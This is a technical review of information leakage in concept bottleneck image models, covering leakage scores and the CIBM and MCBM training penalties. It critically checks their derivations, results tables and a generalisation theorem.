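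Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) introduced Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC) in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. ICC concerns the decision more than the contents of the layer, and they define leakage as a decision that relevant information doesn't support. They used ICC to compare architectures and training strategies, and report that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common image collections with only relevant concepts that contribute positively. This definition helps someone reading an explanation, who needs to know whether the listed concepts justify the answer. It is less suited to the four-species leak, where "red wing" is a relevant concept and the leak is in the difference between 0.91 and 0.83.

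### Do the scores track leakage?

Parisini and colleagues first tested CTL and ICL on hard CBMs, which they treat as free of leakage by construction. Neither score differed significantly from zero on any dataset. They then created conditions that should cause leakage. Removing a large share of the concepts, for instance keeping only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, raised the scores in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear f for a target that depends non-linearly on the concepts raised them in 7 of 9.

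The researchers mainly tested whether the scores predict how a model responds to interventions. They measured this response as the accuracy that f could reach if trained on true labels, minus the accuracy of the model's actual f when it receives true labels. A larger gap means that f relies more on something the labels don't contain. They trained soft and logit models with six to nine values of λ, five times each, in eight settings. Six used synthetic data, and the other two used CUB and HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images.

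| Score | Correlation with the intervention gap | Settings with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 to 0.84 | 8 of 8 |
| ICL | 0.41 to 0.86 | 5 of 8 |
| OIS | −0.06 to 0.82 | 3 of 8 |

CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS in every setting. The paper claims the same for ICL, but in its results ICL was slightly below the OIS in three of the eight settings. CTL's weakest correlation, 0.49, was on the skin images, where the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. The response to interventions is also an imperfect test of leakage, because, as Parisini and colleagues point out, a bad response proves leakage but a good one doesn't rule it out. A measure that detected hidden leaks perfectly might therefore correlate less well with that response.

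Makonnen and colleagues built artificial data in which they could control the amount of leakage. Each input has 500 or 2,500 random features. The first b features determine the concepts. The rest don't affect the concepts, but the researchers mix them into the predicted scores and let them influence a five-class target. Raising b therefore moves information from the leak into the concepts. They tried 30 values of b with two noise levels, 50 or 200 concepts, and 500, 2,000 or 10,000 examples, averaging five runs for each setting.

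Estimating the measure requires two classifiers, one that predicts y from c and another that predicts y from c and ĉ together. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. It fell as b rose in nearly all configurations, as it should. It was most reliable with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and less reliable with a simple neural network. Random forests often produced negative estimates, although the true quantity cannot be negative.

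The negative values arise because the estimate is the difference between two classifiers' average log losses. Each loss is never lower than the true conditional entropy, but the excess can differ between the classifiers. Suppose the true leakage is 0.2 bits, the classifier given only the labels is 0.05 bits worse than ideal, and the one also given 200 noisy scores is 0.3 bits worse. The estimate is then 0.2 + 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.05 bits. Since either classifier can have the larger excess, the estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the leakage.

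The experiment supports using the estimates to rank models, but not their exact values in bits, because Makonnen and colleagues compared them with an expected trend rather than known values. They also used a formula to generate the predicted scores. In a small follow-up with trained joint models, still on synthetic data, estimated leakage fell as λ rose, consistent with what Parisini and colleagues found for CTL and ICL.

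### Information that the predictor doesn't use

The scores describe what the concept layer holds, so they are informative about a model's decisions only if the decisions come from that layer. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Measuring What Matters*. Their task is to sort drawings of fictional robots into two types, and one list of concepts leaves out some of the foot shapes that occur at test time. They trained four kinds of model on this list: the standard CBM; the concept embedding model (CEM); ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a random vector; and the energy-based ECBM, which learns concepts and target from one shared encoding of the image.

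The experiments measured CTL and ICL and included a behavioural test that replaced each model's concept probabilities with its own yes-or-no answers. For example, if a model gives "has antennae" a probability of 0.8, the test sets the concept to "present". This changes none of the model's answers about the concepts, so any drop in accuracy comes from losing the extra information that the probabilities carried.

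| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change with own answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The ECBM leaks the least of the four models, according to the leakage scores. But until someone intervenes, it predicts the robot's type from the image encoding rather than from its concepts, so nothing pushes its concept scores to carry extra information. An intervention makes it switch to the concepts, and on a concept list labelled by an image-and-text model, performance on the affected robots then fell by 44.5 points. The standard CBM's concept scores do hold extra information about the type, but its predictor doesn't use it because it learned from true yes-or-no labels. The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little,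 but the explanation for the ECBM's result doesn't depend on the exact values.

Within one model, the result also depends on which numbers are measured. As Parisini and colleagues put more weight on the concepts in a CEM, leakage in its concept probabilities fell, but the vectors that f receives held more information about other concepts. Someone who measured only the probabilities would have concluded that leakage was falling overall.

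### Why I(x;ĉ) has no single value

The CIBM objective penalises the total information a concept layer keeps about the input, but none of these scores measures that total. It is infinite for almost any noiseless network with continuous inputs, so a researcher has to add noise or round the values to get a useful number, which then depends on the amount of noise or rounding.

In the earlier pixel example, the concept score's signal has a variance of 9, so the score holds 1.66 bits about the input when the noise has a standard deviation of s = 1. It would hold 4.91 bits for s = 0.1 and 8.23 bits for s = 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in the noise adds about 3.3 bits, without any change to the network. The figure of 1.66 bits is a property of the model if the deployed model adds noise with s = 1, but if only the researcher adds the noise, the figure also depends on the researcher's choice of s.

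Choices about how to estimate information have misled researchers before. Several reported that networks compress their inputs during training, but Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that the effect appeared with activation functions that flatten out at both ends and not with the more common ReLU. When researchers round the values, those in the flat regions fall into the same few bins. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, built noise into the network, which makes the information finite and dependent on the weights. They concluded that estimates based on rounding in noiseless networks measure how tightly the network clusters inputs of the same class rather than mutual information.

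CTL and the conditional measure stay finite, because no score can hold more than H(y) bits about the target. But they still need an estimator, and estimators blur fine detail. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) estimates CTL by placing a small bell curve around every observed score, so that the estimate can serve as a training loss. With 1,000 examples, the paper's rule makes the standard deviation of each curve about 27% of the standard deviation of the scores. In the four-species example this is 0.10, which is wider than the gap of 0.08 between species A and B, so the estimated CTL would be about 0.11 instead of 0.5, even though f still receives the exact scores. A model trained to lower this estimate could do so by moving its leak into differences too fine for the estimator to detect, so researchers need to check such a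 model with another measure.

Estimators also have biases that depend on how many numbers they handle at once. Parisini and colleagues therefore don't compute CTL for the CEM's vectors, which would require subtracting an estimate for a single label from an estimate for a 16-number vector.

### A low estimate or a real absence

A probe is a classifier trained to recover some property from the concept layer. Success shows that the information is there, but failure doesn't show that it is absent, because a better probe might succeed. Skirzyński and colleagues tried to recover whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat from the CEM's vectors, using foot designs that were not in the model's training data. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was right between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run, while one trained on robots with the new feet was right at least 99% of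 the time in every run. The vectors therefore contained the foot shape in every run, but in a form from which the first probe couldn't reliably recover it.

Showing that no probe could recover a property requires an upper bound on the information in the scores. Hard scores give a crude bound, since k zeros and ones can hold at most k bits. For the bird models, which have 112 scores, that is far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 equally common species. Adding noise to the scores allows a better bound. The upper bound on I(x;ĉ) that Alemi and colleagues used in training limits what any probe can recover, including one built by an attacker, but it holds only if the deployed network draws the noise rather than passing on the mean μ(x).

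Even if a concept layer keeps only 0.1 bits about the input in total, a probe can still guess a balanced yes-or-no property correctly 68% of the time, and with 0.01 bits 56% of the time. A working concept layer needs many bits for the concepts, so a bound on the total doesn't directly limit the surplus. But the total, I(x;ĉ), is the sum of the information about the true labels, I(c;ĉ), and the surplus, I(x;ĉ|c). A probe for the labels gives a lower bound on I(c;ĉ). If the noise limits the total to 10 bits and the probe recovers 7.5 bits about the labels, at most 2.5 bits can be surplus, whatever form they take.

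## What happens when all information about the input is penalised?

The concepts' information bottleneck model (CIBM) is a concept bottleneck model whose training penalises the total information that the concept layer keeps about the input, I(x;ĉ). Galliamov and colleagues report that, on CUB, a joint model with soft scores identified 72.7% of birds with the penalty and 70.8% without it. Its Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) fell from 4.69 to about 2.0, so it also seems to have leaked less. However, the experiments don't establish whether the penalty caused either change, and I(x;ĉ) rose in this model despite the penalty.

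### The objective and its two trainable versions

Galliamov and colleagues want the concept scores ĉ to hold as much as possible of what the features h hold, and as much as possible about the target y. At first they limit what h may hold about the photograph, which means maximising I(h;ĉ) + I(ĉ;y) − β I(x;h). They then move the penalty to the concept layer. Compressing h would also limit ĉ, because I(x;ĉ) can't exceed I(x;h), but they argue that irrelevant detail might still pass from h into ĉ. The CIBM objective is therefore to maximise

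I(h;ĉ) + I(ĉ;y) − β I(x;ĉ)

Training can't compute these terms exactly, so the researchers derive two losses, IB_B (for "bounded") and IB_E (for "estimator").

For IB_B, they first write the objective in terms of entropies:

H(y) − H(y|ĉ) + (1 − β) H(ĉ) − H(ĉ|h) + β H(ĉ|x)

They then replace the difficult terms with bounds. The task loss L_y is at least H(y|ĉ), and the concept loss L_c is at least H(ĉ|h). The network computes the scores from h alone, so the photograph can't reveal more about them than h does, and H(ĉ|x) is at least H(ĉ|h). Dropping H(y), which is never negative, leaves a lower bound on the objective:

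(1 − β) [H(ĉ) − L_c] − L_y

A last step replaces H(ĉ) with H(ĉ|h), which is never larger. Training then minimises

L_y + (1 − β) [L_c − H(ĉ|h)]

IB_E keeps I(x;ĉ) as a separate term and treats H(y) and H(ĉ) as constants, so training minimises

L_y + L_c + β I(x;ĉ)

H(y) is constant, but H(ĉ) depends on the network's weights. Galliamov and colleagues justify the simplification with a plot for CUB in which the entropy of the concepts settles early in training. If H(ĉ) stays fixed, the penalty can lower I(x;ĉ) = H(ĉ) − H(ĉ|x) only by raising H(ĉ|x), which means adding noise to the scores.

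### When the penalty is a reward

The objective as written doesn't penalise information about the input at any value of β that the researchers tried. This check is the report's own. Suppose ĉ means the same variable in all three terms and h is a fixed function of x, as it is in an ordinary image network. By the data processing inequality, x and h then reveal equally much about ĉ. So I(h;ĉ) = I(x;ĉ), and the objective becomes

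I(ĉ;y) + (1 − β) I(x;ĉ)

At β = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, each bit of information about the photograph adds half a point to the score. It would lower the score only if β were above 1, and the largest value tested was 0.90. The same factor appears in the derivation of IB_B, where the bound multiplies H(ĉ) − H(ĉ|h), which equals I(h;ĉ), by 1 − β.

The trained models escape this problem because the implementation uses two different variables. Its concept loss compares the scores ĉ with the true labels c, so it rewards information about the labels and not about h in general. IB_E therefore approximates

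I(c;ĉ) + I(ĉ;y) − β I(x;ĉ)

The total I(x;ĉ) is the sum of the label information I(c;ĉ) and the surplus I(x;ĉ|c), so this equals

(1 − β) I(c;ĉ) + I(ĉ;y) − β I(x;ĉ|c)

Penalising all information about the input now penalises the surplus information, but it also reduces the reward for label information. The MCBM objective of Almudévar and colleagues instead limits each score to information about its own concept.

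But the objective still rewards surplus information about the target. In the four-species example, the extra bit in the soft "red wing" score improves the objective by 1 through I(ĉ;y) and worsens it by β through the penalty, so at β = 0.5 leaking gives a net improvement of 0.5. The penalty discourages keeping details that predict neither the concepts nor the target, such as the camera angle, but it doesn't remove the incentive to leak that joint training creates.

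In IB_B, however, β appears only in the factor 1 − β, which multiplies both the concept loss and the reward for noise. A larger β therefore weakens the concept supervision and the incentive to add noise, instead of penalising information more heavily.

### One training step

On CUB, a training step for the soft joint model with IB_E works as follows.

1. An Inception network, a standard image classifier, turns each of 128 photographs into features h.
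2. Two single-layer "heads" compute a mean μ_j and a spread σ_j for each of the 112 concepts. The model draws noisy scores, ĉ_j = μ_j + σ_j·ε, as in the method of Alemi and colleagues. These scores are logits.
3. Another single layer, f, predicts the species from the scores, which gives the task loss. Comparing the scores with the true labels gives the concept loss.
4. The program draws a second random batch from the training set and uses it to estimate I(x;ĉ).
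5. The optimiser changes the weights to reduce L_y + L_c + β I(x;ĉ).

The estimate in step 4 follows *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023). It is the average of log p(ĉ|x) − log p(ĉ). The first term is easy to compute because the network has just produced the mean and spread for that photograph. To estimate p(ĉ) in the second term, the program averages the densities of the same ĉ given each photograph in the second batch. Galliamov and colleagues set the number of samples to 64.

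For example, take one concept for which half of the comparison photographs have a mean logit of 2 and the other half −2, all with a spread of 1. Suppose the value drawn for a photograph with mean 2 is ĉ = 2. The density of that photograph's own distribution at this value is 0.399, and the average density across the comparison photographs is about 0.199, so the estimate is log₂(0.399/0.199), or about 1 bit. If all the spreads were 4, the estimate for the same draw would be 0.32 bits. Training can thus reduce the penalty by widening the distributions or by moving their means closer together. The estimate doesn't depend on whether the difference between the distributions reflects the wing colour or something irrelevant.

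IB_B needs no second batch. Because the noise is normal, its entropy is the sum of log σ_j plus a constant, so the entropy term in the loss rewards wider spreads. When this term could also train the image network, species accuracy was only 60.8%, about ten points below the ordinary model. Limiting the size of the gradients raised accuracy to between 65.0% and 66.3%. Galliamov and colleagues then stopped the entropy term's gradient before it reached the image network, so the term trained only the later layers. Accuracy rose to 72.6%, and they used this version in their experiments.

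### Accuracy on three image collections

The table shows the results for the soft joint model, averaged over five runs.

| | Ordinary | IB_B | IB_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, class accuracy | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| CUB, concept accuracy | 95.6% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| AwA2, class accuracy | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| aPY, class accuracy | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

The researchers applied both losses to seven kinds of model: hard and soft CBMs with joint or independent training; ProbCBM; IntCEM, a concept embedding model trained with interventions in mind; and AR-CBM, which predicts concepts in sequence. On CUB, class accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.7 points, but concept accuracy fell in six. An ordinary network without concepts reached 91.9% class accuracy, so most of the gap between it and the concept models remained.

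The AwA2 results don't support the claim in Galliamov and colleagues' abstract that the regularised models "consistently outperform their vanilla counterparts". Class accuracy fell in seven of 14 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 1.3 points, for the hard independent CBM with IB_B. Both losses also reduced the accuracy of AR-CBM, from 88.4% to 87.6% and 87.9%. Concept accuracy fell in 12 of the 14 comparisons.

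On aPY, only the plain soft CBMs made large gains. The other three kinds of model scored 86.3% to 87.3% without the penalty, and neither loss changed their scores by more than one percentage point. Galliamov and colleagues note that their models beat the network without concepts, which reached 86.6%, but IntCEM and AR-CBM already beat it without the penalty.

The largest CUB gain, from 64.4% to 69.1%, is for the hard independent CBM, whose f learns from true labels and should receive only zeros and ones. The researchers state in an appendix that they trained only models that pass soft concept values to f. They don't explain how this fits with the results for hard models. If the regularised "hard" models passed on soft values, the extra detail in those values could account for some of the gain.

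### The leakage scores

The impurity scores appear to be percentages. For the soft joint model on CUB, both losses reduced the OIS from 4.69 to about 2.0 and the Niche Impurity Score from 66.3 to 62.3. The OIS also fell in the other joint models, in ProbCBM and in AR-CBM. In the hard independent CBM it fell only slightly, from 3.77 to 3.58 with one loss and 3.69 with the other, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8.

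Puzzlingly, the regularised soft model scored 2.0, well below the 3.77 of the ordinary hard independent model. Parisini and colleagues also found high values for hard CBMs, so the OIS must depend on something besides leakage. Noise could also lower the OIS without any penalty, because a small network will predict one concept less accurately from another's score if that score is noisy.

Galliamov and colleagues also removed half of the concepts, which makes leakage more useful to a model. When they removed the most informative half, the penalty reduced the soft joint model's OIS from 16.3 to about 13.2, a drop of 19%, compared with 57% for the full set. When they removed a random half, the drop was about 15%. Much of the leakage therefore seems to remain when the concept set is incomplete.

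The leakage results for the other two image collections, AwA2 and aPY, have an unexplained overlap with those for CUB. In the paper, which carries the ICLR 2026 conference heading, the AwA2 results for the ordinary ProbCBM and AR-CBM match the CUB results in every mean and standard deviation. The conference poster by Galliamov and colleagues repeats the CUB figures. All 72 means in the aPY table are within 0.1 of the corresponding AwA2 means, although many of the standard deviations are between 1 and 2. Such close agreement would be surprising if the results were measured separately, because the collections have different images and concepts. One possible explanation is an error in preparing the tables. Until the researchers clarify this, only the CUB leakage results can be relied on.

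### Interventions and corrupted concepts

Galliamov and colleagues simulated interventions on randomly chosen groups of concepts and plotted accuracy against the number of corrected groups. They report that accuracy rose steadily in the regularised models. In the ordinary soft joint model, accuracy dipped partway through, which they attribute to leakage. Hard models started lower and improved slowly, but reached high accuracy once most groups had been corrected.

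They summarise each curve by its average accuracy over all numbers of corrected groups. On AwA2, the average for the soft joint model rose from 84.8 to 91.5 with IB_B and 92.2 with IB_E. On CUB, it rose from 54.4 to 65.6 with IB_B and 64.6 with IB_E.

The CUB averages don't fit the curves, by this report's own check. The model with IB_B starts at 72.7% accuracy, so an average of 65.6 would mean that corrections made it worse overall. The averages may come from different runs or use a different scale, so it is safer to use them to compare models than to read them as accuracies.

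To test how bad concepts affect the models, Galliamov and colleagues also replaced some of the 112 bird concepts with random ones and measured the same average.

| Random concepts | Ordinary | IB_B | IB_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| 8 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 60.1 |
| 16 | 50.7 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| 32 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 51.2 |
| 64 | 32.1 | 30.5 | 29.3 |

The regularised models are 5 to 7 points better than the ordinary model with 32 random concepts, but slightly worse with 64. They also lose more in total, about 35 points compared with 22. Galliamov and colleagues regard this sensitivity as useful because a person choosing between two sets of concept annotations could train a CIBM on each and see which does better. It is a weakness for someone who has to work with unreliable labels. The IB_B result for eight random concepts is far below the neighbouring results,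 and the researchers give no standard deviations, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

This is the paper's only test of robustness to wrong labels. Galliamov and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks or test on changed images.

### Did the penalty cause the gains?

If the penalty caused the gains, changing its strength should change accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues trained the soft joint model with six values of β from 0.10 to 0.90. On CUB, accuracy with IB_E stayed between 72.4% and 72.9%, and was 72.8% at the lowest β and 72.6% at the highest. Accuracy with either loss varied by at most 0.7 points on AwA2 and 0.6 on aPY. The researchers call these results inconclusive and chose β = 0.5.

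A small penalty might already provide the whole benefit. But the regularised models also have noisy heads, which the ordinary ones lack, and noise during training can improve accuracy by itself. If f receives a slightly different score each time, it can't rely on tiny differences that happen to identify individual training photographs. The paper doesn't include a run with the same noisy heads and β = 0, which would separate the two explanations for IB_E.

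Only IB_E penalises an estimate of I(x;ĉ), yet the two losses give results 0.1 points apart in the main CUB results for the soft joint model. This also suggests that the effect may come from what they share, namely the noise and the two prediction losses. The results on aPY are less clear. ProbCBM, which already uses random concept vectors, reaches 86.3% there without the penalty, about the same as the soft joint model with it, but IntCEM does slightly better than both with neither the noisy heads nor the penalty.

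Some of the smaller differences may come from variation between sets of runs. For the hard independent CBM with IB_E on CUB, one table gives 69.1% and another 67.9%, both with a printed standard deviation of 0.000. For the soft joint model with IB_E on AwA2, the main table gives 87.4%, below the ordinary model's 87.6%, but the β table gives 88.3% for the same setting. The printed deviations therefore understate the uncertainty, so gains or losses of about one point are weak evidence.

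The CUB gain of nearly two points in the soft joint model is more dependable. It also appeared when Galliamov and colleagues used a different image network, ResNet-18, where accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.1% and 70.3% in the two regularised models. They took the baseline figures from earlier papers, but report that their own reruns agreed to within one standard deviation. Training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 100 raised the ordinary model to 79.5% and the regularised ones to 80.6% and 81.0%. Regularisation therefore still helped after longer training, but by much less than the 8.7 points that longer training added to the ordinary model.

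### The penalised information went up

Galliamov and colleagues tracked I(x;ĉ) and I(ĉ;y) during training. In IntCEM, the penalty lowered the information about the input, as intended. The results for AR-CBM were noisy. In the soft joint CBM, however, which provides the main results, the regularised models held more information about the input than the unregularised one.

The researchers attribute this to the ordinary CBM compressing too much and discarding features it needs. On this view, the regularised model first learns more about the target and then removes only what is irrelevant, so the total information about the input can rise while the irrelevant part falls. They cite the regularised model's higher I(ĉ;y), better accuracy and lower impurity scores as evidence that the additional information is useful.

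This is possible, and CUB offers a way to check it. The species and the majority-voted labels, which *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) also describes, determine each other. So I(c;ĉ) = I(ĉ;y), and the surplus is simply

I(x;ĉ|c) = I(x;ĉ) − I(ĉ;y)

The surplus is I(x;ĉ) − I(ĉ;y), so if I(x;ĉ) rose, the surplus fell only if I(ĉ;y) rose by more. Galliamov and colleagues plot both quantities but don't report the difference.

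The reported rise may also come from how the information was measured. The ordinary CBM has no noisy heads, and without noise I(x;ĉ) has no useful finite value. The researchers don't state what noise they assumed for this model. If they assumed a wider spread than the regularised model learned, the ordinary model would appear more compressed even if its scores distinguished photographs equally well. Their sampling method is also biased, because a small comparison batch tends to make log p(ĉ) too low and the information estimate too high, by an amount that depends on the spreads. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the regularised model holds more information, but it leaves no direct evidence that the penalty compressed that model's concept layer.

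### The generalisation theorem

Galliamov and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect better performance on new photographs. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which treats training as choosing a probability distribution Q over the network's weights and compares it with a distribution P fixed in advance. For N training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true loss ≤ training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + K) / 2N], where K = ln(2√N/δ)

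The further training moves the weights from P, the weaker the guarantee. The theorem states that the true loss of a CIBM is at most B − Δ, where B is this bound for the ordinary CBM and

Δ = D · (1 / (2√[2N(KL(Q_CBM‖P) + K)]) − β)

Here D is the amount by which the penalty reduces the divergence from P. The guarantee improves only if Δ is positive, so β has to be smaller than the fraction in the brackets. The researchers say that β must be "sufficiently small" but don't calculate how small.

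The following calculation is this report's own. CUB has 4,796 training images in their split. With δ = 0.05, K is 7.9. Even if training the ordinary CBM didn't move the weights from P at all, β would have to be below

1 / (2√[2 × 4,796 × 7.9]) ≈ 0.0018

The experiments used β = 0.5, which is about 275 times the limit, and even the smallest value in the β test was 55 times the limit. For a trained network with a divergence of 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.00005. At β = 0.5, a positive D makes Δ negative, so the theorem gives the CIBM a weaker guarantee than the ordinary model has.

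The proof also has a gap, again by this report's reading. The CIBM loss penalises I(x;ĉ), which describes the concept scores, but the bound requires a small KL(Q‖P), which describes the weights. To connect the two, the researchers cite Achille and Soatto for the inequality I(x;ĉ) ≤ I(data;weights), whose upper limit is the average divergence from P. They then replace I(x;ĉ) with this limit and conclude that CIBM training minimises the limit too.

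Minimising a quantity doesn't necessarily minimise an upper bound on it. Suppose two networks have the same training loss. Network A keeps 2 bits about the input and has a divergence of 100, while network B keeps 3 bits and has a divergence of 50. The information penalty is lower for A, but the generalisation bound is better for B. So D may be zero or negative, whereas the proof assumes it is positive.

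The inequality doesn't hold in the general form that the proof uses. A network with random weights that has never seen the training set has I(data;weights) = 0, but its scores still change with the photograph, so I(x;ĉ) is greater than zero. The standard bound also assumes that the loss has a fixed maximum, which cross-entropy doesn't have.

Kawaguchi and colleagues, whose estimator CIBM uses, keep the two kinds of information separate. They prove that the gap between training loss and true loss shrinks when the sum of two terms is small. The first term, written here as I(x;ĉ|y), is the information about the input beyond the target. The second is the information that the encoder's weights contain about the training set. They explain that the second term is necessary because an encoder can keep little information about each input and still overfit the training data.

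## What happens when only information beyond the concept labels is penalised?

A minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM) penalises the information each concept score holds about the photograph beyond that concept's own label, I(ĉ_j;x|c_j). Almudévar and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. Unlike the CIBM penalty, it lets the model keep all the information in the labels. In their experiments, a strong enough penalty could remove all the unlabelled information. Doing so ruined the model's accuracy on one image collection, while a moderate penalty barely reduced accuracy on another.

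### Room for a photograph behind the decimal point

A concept score can encode an entire photograph and still give a low concept loss. Suppose a network writes all the pixel values of a photograph of a red-winged bird as one string of digits, puts the string after a decimal point and adds 3. The resulting logit lies between 3 and 4, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.95 to 0.98, so the concept loss is low. If the wing isn't red, the network can subtract the same kind of number from −3, which also gives a low loss. In both cases, the photograph can be recovered from the logit's digits, while its sign shows whether the wing is red.

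No real network learns this code, but reducing the concept loss further wouldn't rule it out. Almudévar and colleagues conclude that an ordinary CBM has no true bottleneck, so it is unclear what a score means or what happens when a person overwrites it.

A penalty on the total information, I(x;ĉ_j), would also apply to information about whether the wing is red, which is why the CIBM's reward for label information shrinks as β grows. Conditioning on c_j removes this conflict. If all red-winged birds produce the same distribution of scores, and all other birds share a different one, then I(ĉ_j;x|c_j) is zero and the score still identifies the concept. The weight on the penalty, γ, can therefore grow without penalising information about the label.

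### From conditional information to squared error

The derivation follows the same route as the penalty of Alemi and colleagues, but with a separate target for each label. The encoder computes a mean μ_j(x) and adds normal noise with a fixed standard deviation σ, so each photograph produces a cloud of scores, p(ĉ_j|x). The label has no further influence on the score once the photograph is known, so

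I(ĉ_j;x|c_j) = average over x and c_j of KL(p(ĉ_j|x) ‖ p(ĉ_j|c_j))

Here p(ĉ_j|c_j) is the mixture of the clouds of all photographs with label c_j. The penalty is zero when each photograph's cloud matches the mixture for its label.

Nobody can compute this mixture exactly, so Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a target distribution q(ĉ_j|c_j) that depends only on the label. As before, the replacement can only raise the average:

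average of KL(p(ĉ_j|x) ‖ q(ĉ_j|c_j)) = I(ĉ_j;x|c_j) + average of KL(p(ĉ_j|c_j) ‖ q(ĉ_j|c_j))

The last term is never negative, so training that lowers the left-hand side lowers an upper bound on the unwanted information.

Now let the target also be a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on a value t(c_j). The divergence between two normal distributions of equal width depends only on the distance between their centres:

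KL = (μ_j(x) − t(c_j))² / 2σ²

For a yes-or-no concept, t is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and σ is 1. The full loss is then the ordinary joint loss plus the weighted penalty:

L_y + λ L_c + γ Σ_j (μ_j(x) − t(c_j))² / 2σ²

The information penalty is therefore a squared error. Unlike the IB_E version of the CIBM, it needs no second batch of photographs and no estimate of a mixture. It also has its minimum at a single point, whereas the usual concept loss keeps falling as a red-winged bird's logit rises from 3 to 5 to 10, which leaves the network a wide range of acceptable values in which to store other information.

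### Three photographs and their penalties

Suppose two photographs show birds with red wings and a third shows a bird without them. The formula gives the penalty in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Photograph | Label | Mean score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | red wing | 3 | (3 − 3)²/2 = 0 |
| Second | red wing | 1 | (1 − 3)²/2 = 2 nats, or 2.9 bits |
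| Third | no red wing | −3 | (−3 + 3)²/2 = 0 |

The first and third photographs have very different scores, but neither incurs a penalty, because the difference reflects the label. The first and second share a label, so the difference of 2 between their scores must reflect something else. Alemi and colleagues' penalty, which compares every photograph with a standard normal distribution, would be 4.5 nats each for the first and third photographs and only 0.5 for the second.

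The penalty overstates the leak in this example. If the first two photographs are equally common among red-winged birds, their average penalty is 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, but their noisy scores overlap and carry only about 0.49 bits about which photograph produced them. The rest of the penalty is for distance from the target. If both photographs had a mean score of 1, the score couldn't distinguish them at all, yet each would still have a penalty of 2 nats.

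A zero penalty also doesn't show which part of the photograph the network used. If all the red-winged birds in the training set sit in marshes and no other birds do, a network could output +3 for every marsh and −3 for everything else. Its penalty would be zero, but it would fail on a red-winged bird in a garden. The penalty removes only background information that the label doesn't already imply, and in this training set the label implies whether the background is a marsh.

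### When a leak stops being worth it

The penalties on individual scores also limit what all the scores can leak together. Because the noise in each score is independent, the same argument applied to the whole layer gives

I(x;ĉ|c) ≤ average of Σ_j (μ_j(x) − t(c_j))² / 2σ²

This covers leaks detectable only from several scores together, which measures such as CTL miss. Like the bound of Alemi and colleagues, it holds only if f receives the noisy scores rather than the means.

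The inequality also indicates how large γ has to be. A leak can't lower the task loss by more than the information it adds about the target, and that can't exceed the information it adds about the photograph. So if the photographs show every concept clearly, and the loss sums the penalties as above, then for γ of at least 1 a leak raises the penalty term by at least as much as it lowers the task loss. (The noise occasionally puts a score on the wrong side of zero, about once in 740 draws at a mean of 3, so a small shift away from zero can still pay.)

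When γ is below 1, the model can lower its total loss by leaking some information. In the four-species example, species A and B both have red wings, and telling them apart lowers the task loss. At γ = 0.5, the best compromise gives species A a mean "red wing" score of about 3.9 and species B a mean of about 2.1. The score then leaks roughly 0.4 of the 1 bit needed to separate them completely. As γ approaches 1, both means move towards 3, so the leak shrinks. The CIBM can't remove the leak this way, because a β large enough to stop it would also remove the reward for keeping information about the labels.

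### What the penalty removed

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage directly on five image collections by withholding known properties, or nuisances, from the concept set. A model trained without labels for a property should hold no information about it beyond what the remaining labels imply. To test this, they used the withheld labels to measure the share of the uncertainty about the nuisances that the concept scores remove. They looked separately at nuisances irrelevant to the task, since the task loss gives a model no reason to keep information about them.

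They trained MCBMs with a low, a medium and a high γ. These values differ between collections, so a low γ on one isn't comparable with a low γ on another. The clearest results come from MPI3D, a collection of images of a robot arm holding an object. Properties such as the object's colour and size, the background and the camera height vary independently across the images.

| | CBM | Low γ | Medium γ | High γ |
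|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, nuisance information | 28.1% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D, task accuracy | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% |
| CUB, task accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |

The top row is much better evidence than anything available for the CIBM, whose results hardly changed with β. The measured quantity is close to the one the loss penalises, and it falls each time the penalty gets stronger, eventually reaching zero.

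The second row shows that the ordinary CBM needed information beyond the concept labels to reach 99.9% accuracy. Once the high penalty confined each score to its label, three quarters of the answers were wrong. The 99.9% accuracy was therefore not evidence that the model reasoned from the labelled concepts alone.

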